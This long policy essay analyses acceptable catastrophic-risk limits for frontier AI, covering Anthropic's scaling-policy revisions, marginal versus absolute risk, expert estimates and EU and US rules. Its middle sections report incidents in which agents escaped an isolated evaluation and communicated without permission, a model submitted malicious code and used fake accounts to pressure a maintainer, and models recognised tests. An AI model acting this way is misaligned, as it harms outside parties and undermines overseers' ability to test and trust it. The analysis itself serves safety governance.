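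Copies of the same model also share its faults. If 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident in a given year, and their failures are independent, there will be about one accident a year on average and almost no chance that all the copies fail together. If instead a shared hidden fault would make them all fail at once, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this happens in a given year. The expected number of accidents is the same, but the F–N curves would be very different. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that the combined effects of several models could exceed a company's risk threshold even if each model is below it.

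### Scenarios that nobody included

An estimate built from a list of events leaves out any event nobody thought of. Kasirzadeh found this problem in Anthropic's first safety framework, which counted only devastation that a model caused directly, so it could miss a war that an AI arms race had contributed to.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that the agents had also communicated with one another without permission. A risk estimate that assumed the isolation would hold would have put the chance of an attack on an outside company at zero. In the equation used by Ord and colleagues, that zero applies only if the assumption is correct. The whole risk was in the equation's second term, which covers the chance that the isolation would fail and the harm that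 would follow.

In its own tests that month, AISI deliberately gave models internet access. AISI (2026) reported that Mythos 5 used this access to submit malicious code to a real software project and create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Testers who asked only whether a model could escape would have missed the danger that it would misuse access they had given it.

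### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind cannot reveal how it behaves otherwise. According to 凤凰网, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had described AISI's approach to such tests in the spring, although the December test may have used different scenarios. The researchers gave a model the role of research assistant inside a simulated AI company, then examined whether it sabotaged safety research and whether it could tell such scenarios from real use. AISI has since found that all the models it tested could reliably tell the difference when prompted. Two of them, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, never spontaneously attempted sabotage, but the institute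 could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test.

The 96% figure does not measure how much suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour. If suspicion made no difference, 3,000 passed runs would all count as evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. In the worst case, the model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of those runs, only the other 120 would count, and the upper bound would rise to 1 in 40.

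Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity, and another model scores the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The direction matters because a model might also behave worse in a test if it believes its actions have no real consequences.

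As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, it may become harder to tell from their written reasoning whether they have recognised a test. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

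### How far expert estimates diverge

There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, so estimates of their probability rest on judgement and differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Both exercises predate today's models. The company heads Whitworth cites put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

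Differences between the questions explain part of this range, since "catastrophe" is broader than extinction and the company heads gave no time period. But both groups in the tournament answered the same question, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

Whether the disagreement matters depends on the limit. Jones's model, in the version with a single gamble and 10% growth, accepts a chance of extinction of up to 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how quickly the value of extra money falls:

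| Estimate | Chance | Limit of 4.9% (γ = 2) | Limit of 1.9% (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Within | Within |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 3% | Within | Above |
| AI researchers | 5% | Slightly above | Above |
| Company heads | 10% to 25% | Above | Above |

All four estimates exceed Russell's limit. Even the lowest, 0.38%, is about 1 in 20,000 per year if spread evenly over the rest of the century, which is about 5,000 times the lenient end of his range. It therefore matters which experts are right if the acceptable risk is a few per cent, but not if it is Russell's limit.

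Waiting will not easily settle the question either. Under all of these estimates, the most likely outcome is no catastrophe, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the higher estimates.

### Responses to deep uncertainty

A safety margin keeps the estimated risk well below the limit to allow for error. Kasirzadeh recommends larger margins for more capable models, so that developers would apply strict safeguards even when the estimated risk was below the usual threshold. Margins work best when analysts know roughly how wrong their estimate might be. In the ransomware example, the estimate was uncertain by a factor of nine, so a ninefold margin would cover most of the error. But a flawed argument can make an estimate wrong by a factor of 1,000, and nobody can calculate a margin for a scenario that the analysis leaves out.

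A worst-case bound replaces an unknown probability with the highest value it could have. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied how to make cautious claims when experts are unsure of a failure probability. Take an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. At worst, the system fails at exactly that rate if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong:

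(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.01

The bound is about 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% doubt. To get it below one in a million, the expert would have to be more than 99.9999% confident. A worst-case bound can therefore be useful when the risk limit is moderate, but for AI catastrophe it would mostly show that nobody is certain enough to support a limit that low.

A precautionary approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Kasirzadeh suggests this approach for the most capable models until better tests exist, along with longer testing and gradual release. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and the essay argues that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise,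 contested probabilities.

Critics of precaution object that if even a tiny chance of an enormous harm is enough to stop a project, anyone could stop any project by claiming that it might destroy the world. This problem is called Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues reply to a similar objection that some actions, such as dropping a pencil, have no plausible way of destroying the world. For these actions, disaster seems just as likely to follow from not acting, so the two possibilities cancel out.

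These replies justify taking AI risk seriously, but they do not determine how much proof to require. If developers had to prove that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 100 million, none currently could, so the rule would amount to a ban. A weaker requirement would allow some models through, but someone would have to decide how strict to make it, and delay also harms people, as it does with medicines.

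Reviewers can check each claim in a safety case like those Google's staff write against its evidence and look for the weakest step. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended explicit claims for critical software, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this approach for the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. One of its eight claims is that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The company supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

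If each of the four lines of evidence had a 1 in 5 chance of being misleading, and their errors were independent, the chance that all four are misleading would be 1 in 625. But test recognition could undermine both the latest results and the good record of earlier models. If those two lines of evidence always failed together, the chance would rise to 1 in 125. Anthropic lists unexpectedly common test recognition among the limitations of its argument, but it uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" rather than numbers, so readers cannot do this calculation for its claims.

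Outside reviewers can find errors that a company has missed if they have enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

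Near misses can provide evidence of risks that nobody had imagined. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It added tests of the same behaviour, including a hacking challenge with no permitted solution. It also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its testing.

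Near misses can also test a risk estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest that if an analysis predicts how often smaller accidents should happen, people can compare that with how often they do. A developer that predicts one serious security incident a year and sees ten has good reason to distrust its estimate of larger disasters too. This test requires a complete count, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. It also requires some idea of how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe, and nobody yet has the data to tell whether that is closer to one in 1,000 or one in a million. With ten near misses a year, the first rate implies a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, and the second implies 1 in 100,000.

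## Absolute risk, marginal risk and Anthropic's change of policy

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its models below acceptable levels. Since February 2026 its policy has made many of its stronger safeguards depend on what other AI companies do. The earlier promise concerned absolute risk, which is a model's total risk, while the new policy leaves room for arguments about marginal risk, which is only the risk the model adds. A company that switches from absolute to marginal risk may be able to release a model it would otherwise have held back, without changing the model or its safeguards.

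### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that together raise the chance of a catastrophic attack from almost nothing to 5 in 1,000 a year. If only one of the models existed, the chance would be 4 in 1,000, because most attackers would use that one. If one company withdrew its model, most of the attackers using it would switch to another, and the chance would fall only to 4.8 in 1,000. Each model therefore has an absolute risk of 4 in 1,000 and a marginal risk of 0.2 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, all five models pass on marginal risk but fail on absolute risk.

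The five marginal risks add up to 1 in 1,000, a fifth of the risk that the models create together. The rest would disappear only if several companies withdrew at once, so under a marginal test, no company is responsible for it.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. A company that wants to know how much safer the world would be without its model needs the figure of 0.2, while a regulator with power over all five companies needs the total. The two measures are equal when a company has no rivals, so the first company to build a dangerous model adds the full 4 in 1,000 and cannot use other companies' models as an excuse.

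### Small steps from a rising baseline

Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the existing risk by up to 10%, and the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year. After ten releases it could reach 2.6 in 10,000, and after 24 nearly 1 in 1,000. If five companies each released five models in a year, they could raise the risk tenfold without breaking the rule. A rule that capped the total risk at 10% above the original 1 in 10,000 would prohibit a second 10% increase.

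A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. As public tools improve, it overstates the risk a new model adds, because it counts help that an attacker could now get elsewhere. Anthropic nonetheless uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares the help a model gives with the help available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

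The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a different comparison, a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new train or metro system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, although its designers may accept more of one danger if they reduce another. If one passenger dies in every 100 million journeys on the existing line, the death rate on the new line may not be higher. The new line can then be the comparison for the next one, so the permitted rate can fall over time but not rise.

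GAMAB compares the whole risk of the new system with the whole risk of the old one, so it would not allow the 10% steps. It would be a demanding rule for AI. If a new model were twice as useful to attackers as the last one, its safeguards would have to let through half as many attackers. But a sixth model as dangerous as each of the first five would pass, because the rule does not limit the number of systems. It also assumes that the existing risk is acceptable, which is much less certain for AI than for railways.

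### From the 2023 promise to version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic matched groups of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what its models could do, rather than defining an acceptable level of risk as a probability. A model that passed a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if those were not ready.

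Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the policy more flexible. Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance and required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a fixed safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold because testers could not measure the buffer reliably. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which protect mainly against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2, released that month, no longer required ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

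The promise to pause always had an exception. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that version 2.0 of the policy broadened this exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding.

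By early 2026, one of the thresholds had become hard to apply. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise to pause.

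### The collective-action argument

Anthropic made the change mainly because it believed the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses alone, it may fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research, and leave companies with weaker safeguards to set the pace of development. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose the risk is 5 in 1,000 a year while a careful company and a careless one both develop AI. If both pause, the risk falls to 1 in 1,000. If only the careful company pauses, its customers and researchers move to the careless one, and the risk rises to 6 in 1,000. A promise by the careful company to pause whatever others do would therefore raise the risk if the careless company kept developing AI.

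The conclusion depends on that figure of 6. If a lone pause slowed the race or persuaded governments to act, the risk might fall to 4, and the old promise would be the better policy. Nobody has measured this effect. Anthropic also influences how fast its rivals move. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that others copy its models by training on their outputs, use Claude to develop their AI and learn from its research. A company that treats its rivals' progress as a given baseline may therefore overlook its own contribution to that progress.

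Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly. No single company could provide some of the safeguards that later models might need, since the research institute RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

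### Company plans and industry recommendations

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers four dangers:

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
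| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons | Apply similar safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' behaviour, on monitoring and on the level of risk | Make a strong argument that models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue new security methods, keep and analyse records of AI development, audit models and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers leading states, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

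The two columns differ most in the last row. The industry recommendation would probably require a company to protect its models against theft by states and to restrict even its chief executive's use of them. Anthropic's plan is a list of projects, and the company says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced would be safe. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it grades publicly but does not treat as firm commitments.

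Anthropic has had trouble defining the last threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Version 3.4 added that the threshold has not been crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that other obstacles might keep offsetting the help from AI and prevent progress from continually accelerating.

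### When the board and the trust must approve

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether its analysis supports the company's plans. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors.

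If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. When Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must set out the benefits and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the example of the five companies, the chief executive could approve a model whose absolute risk was low, but the executives would need the board and the trust to agree before they could justify a model by its marginal risk of 0.2 in 1,000.

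This is a useful check, but the executives make the judgements that trigger it. Anthropic has so far rated every risk it covers as low or very low, so it has had little need to argue from marginal risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report. Otherwise, a full outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

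### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 contains two promises to delay development or release, both limited to models past the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

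Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the case the collective-action argument is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay a model while doing so.

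Events in August 2026 showed the limits of these promises. OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of its possible cyber abilities, while Anthropic was making heavy internal use of an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted an analyst who considered Anthropic "essentially in the lead" and found it notable that the company had not committed to an internal pause. Even a clear lead would not have triggered the first promise, because Anthropic had concluded that none of its models had crossed the research threshold.

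OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, by contrast, starts from the company's own required safeguards and lets it reduce them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's policy from 2024 to 2026 but has more conditions.

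Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. If most attackers would use the rival's model anyway, OpenAI could argue that lowering its figure to 80% would add little risk. A third company with the same clause could then go down to 70%. Both companies' safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's, so requiring them to stay ahead of the worst company slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent it. The public announcement may be the stronger protection, since it lets critics challenge the claim that the reduction adds little risk.

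### GovAI's criticisms and final view

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation, and a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would attract less attention. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without becoming more open in return.

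In some of their criticisms, they accept Anthropic's reasoning but want it to do more. If the problem is collective, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models. They also say that Anthropic largely oversees itself, because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from its reports.

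They came to see the change more favourably as they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. The third option was to drop the promise, say so openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also valued reports that cover models in internal use and explain why the company goes ahead, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards.

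This is a sensible defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it gives less reason to trust the replacement promises, because Anthropic can change those too. The company revised the policy four times in the five months after version 3.0. Many of the changes were clarifications, and one strengthened the trust's role, but two redefined the research threshold, which determines when several other duties apply. Thezvi expects AI companies to alter a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger grounds to change a rule when a model is about to break it.

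### The February 2026 report and METR's review

In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones as "low" with substantial uncertainty. It assessed marginal risk relative to other developers' systems. For absolute risk, it asked how dangerous the whole industry would be if every developer had similar models and practices. This is stricter than asking how much risk one company's models pose by themselves, because a company cannot then treat its own share as too small to matter.

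The rating for automated research relied on the claim that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all of Anthropic's AI research. The tests gave this claim only limited support. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, and a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also surveyed 16 technical staff and reported that none thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

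METR reviewed this part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 respondents had been chosen at random, their "no" answers would be consistent with up to 18% of the staff thinking "yes", at 95% confidence. More fundamentally, METR objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument did not cover.

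METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A company can thus reach a correct rating with a weak argument, and it might miss the danger in a later model if it uses the same argument again.

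METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and prepared a second version of its review that accounted for the changes. That version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In its August report Anthropic added a test, CoBench, made from technical problems that its staff had already solved. According to thezvi, Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can follow the scores from one report to the next, though the 85% figure is a judgement.

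### The higher ratings of August 2026

Anthropic's rating for harm from misaligned models had been close to changing for months. In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. In June, it described the risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its safety documentation and "very low" in the main text, and later corrected the summary to match. People outside the company could not have worked out which rating was right, because neither corresponded to a stated probability.

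The August report raised the rating to "low" because of incidents in which Claude models had acted against outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. In the incidents reported in July, it says, they reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it had become less sure of them.

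Anthropic rated as low the risk that somebody would deliberately train a model to misbehave. Thezvi pointed out that the overall risk therefore could not have been very low, even without the incidents, because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Thezvi would have been inclined to rate it as medium.

Other ratings rose too. Thezvi reports that Anthropic now called the risk from automated research low, with less confidence than before. Axios quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had also processed 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological-weapons filters for eleven months. The August report retrospectively raised one of the February ratings from very low to low. Thezvi writes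 that Anthropic's main concern about the missing filters was that they made similar undiscovered mistakes more likely.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later in the year, it again attributed its rating to increased uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027 under its own timetable.

### What "low" means

Thezvi found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the August report, but Anthropic gave some probabilities for new biological or chemical weapons. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance of somebody then using the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Thezvi reports overall estimates of between 1 in 20,000 and 1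 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to ten such groups.

Anthropic expected such an attack to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. In February it had cited an estimate that the pandemic killed 7 to 13 million people. If ten times the damage meant ten times the deaths, the top of the range would mean 140,000 to 260,000 expected deaths a year, and the bottom 350 to 650. Anthropic described biological risk as low but not negligible, so readers can't tell which end of the range it meant. Part of this danger would exist without AI. Thezvi also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps, and considers several of the figures too low.

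Anthropic gave a relative measure for sabotage. In February it said it was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half. Such sabotage would add at least 1 in 2,000 if that chance was already 1 in 1,000, but at least 1 in 20 if it was 1 in 10. Comparing the added risk with an absolute limit therefore requires knowing the starting chance.

### Justifying the risk by its benefits

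In version 3.4, the policy's stated aim is to make sure that the benefits of Anthropic's models exceed their costs. In February the company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", reasoning that the risks were low and that staying in business allowed it to do useful things, such as putting AI to especially beneficial uses, showing other companies that safeguards are practical, and informing the public about AI. It reached the same conclusion in August, citing among other things its delayed release of Mythos Preview and its support for safety laws.

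Much of this argument is about reducing the danger from other companies, so it can be checked with the example of the five companies. Suppose Anthropic is one of them, its model adds 0.2 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, and the other four companies add 4.8. If Anthropic's example and lobbying reduced the others' share by a tenth, the yearly risk would fall by 0.48 in 1,000, more than twice what Anthropic's model adds. But if competition from Anthropic also made the others hurry and raised their share by a tenth, the increase would cancel that reduction, and the 0.2 from Anthropic's model would remain.

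Anthropic supported its conclusion with examples but did not estimate either effect. Thezvi thinks several of the claimed benefits are real but doubts that Anthropic can judge them objectively. Raman and her co-authors would count benefits only when risk is below a fixed limit. Apart from its promises about competitors, Anthropic's policy sets no limit on the risk that large enough benefits could justify.

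## What laws, codes and governments require

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, and neither does Anthropic's policy. Under most of these laws, developers choose their own limits and must keep to them, so a developer is more likely to break the law by ignoring its limit than by choosing a lenient one.

| Instrument | Who sets the acceptable level | If a developer exceeds it | Status in December 2026 |
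|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, subject to later review | Fines or removal from the market | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable models | The provider, in advance | It must reduce the risk before going ahead | Voluntary, but supports binding duties |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Fines for breaking its own framework | In force |
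| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Fines for breaking its own framework | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Nobody yet | No legal penalty | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Nobody | No legal penalty | Voluntary |
| China's content standard | A national standards body | Regulators can refuse to register the service | In force |

### Europe's high-risk systems

Many rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or forms part of a medical device. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to identify foreseeable hazards and reduce them through design "as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls for the hazards it cannot eliminate. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the whole system, must be "judged to be acceptable".

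The Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, or to whom. The provider judges this first, but a national authority can later disagree and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand. Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applications, and decides that the tool may wrongly reject up to 2% of qualified applicants. If 250,000 qualified people apply through it each year, it may wrongly reject 5,000 of them. A competitor could set its own threshold at 4%.

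The duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible does not mention cost, so read literally, it is stricter than Britain's ALARP test. Courts have not yet had to decide whether a provider must pay for every improvement engineers can devise.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

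### Europe's most capable models

The AI Act covers frontier models in a separate part, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reported that the threshold covered every frontier model at the time, but that this might change. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The Act therefore uses compute as a first filter, much as Koessler and her co-authors recommended.

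Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not define how much systemic risk may remain. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a procedure for deciding. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the Act. Under the safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted, a provider takes five steps:

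1. It identifies the systemic risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these four, it defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. It may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be above the model's present level.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that method.
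4. It compares the model with these criteria, leaving a safety margin.
5. It continues developing, releasing or using the model only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. If necessary, it must withhold or recall the model.

The margin has to allow for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests failed to bring out its full ability, and that users get round the safeguards. If a provider sets a tier at a score of 40% on a virology test and chooses a margin of ten percentage points, it would treat a model that scores 35% as having reached the tier. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so another provider could choose two points and treat the same model as below the tier.

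The duty to judge the overall risk matters because the risks allowed under separate limits can add up. If a provider accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four risks, the total would be about 4 in 1,000 a year. Most of the company frameworks described earlier assess each risk separately.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must define their criteria beforehand. This constrains them, though they can still revise their frameworks before the next model. Signatories must also give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. Officials can therefore question a weak justification, but they have no official figure to compare it with.

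METR (2025) has published a sample framework for companies, based mainly on the Code. It includes sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on estimating when future models will reach higher tiers. Such a forecast gives a company time to build safeguards that might otherwise delay a release. Another section covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, for which the Code allows a lighter assessment. This resembles the railway principle that a new system should be at least as good as the old one, and it has the same weakness, since a new model may meet this standard and still be too dangerous if the earlier one was.

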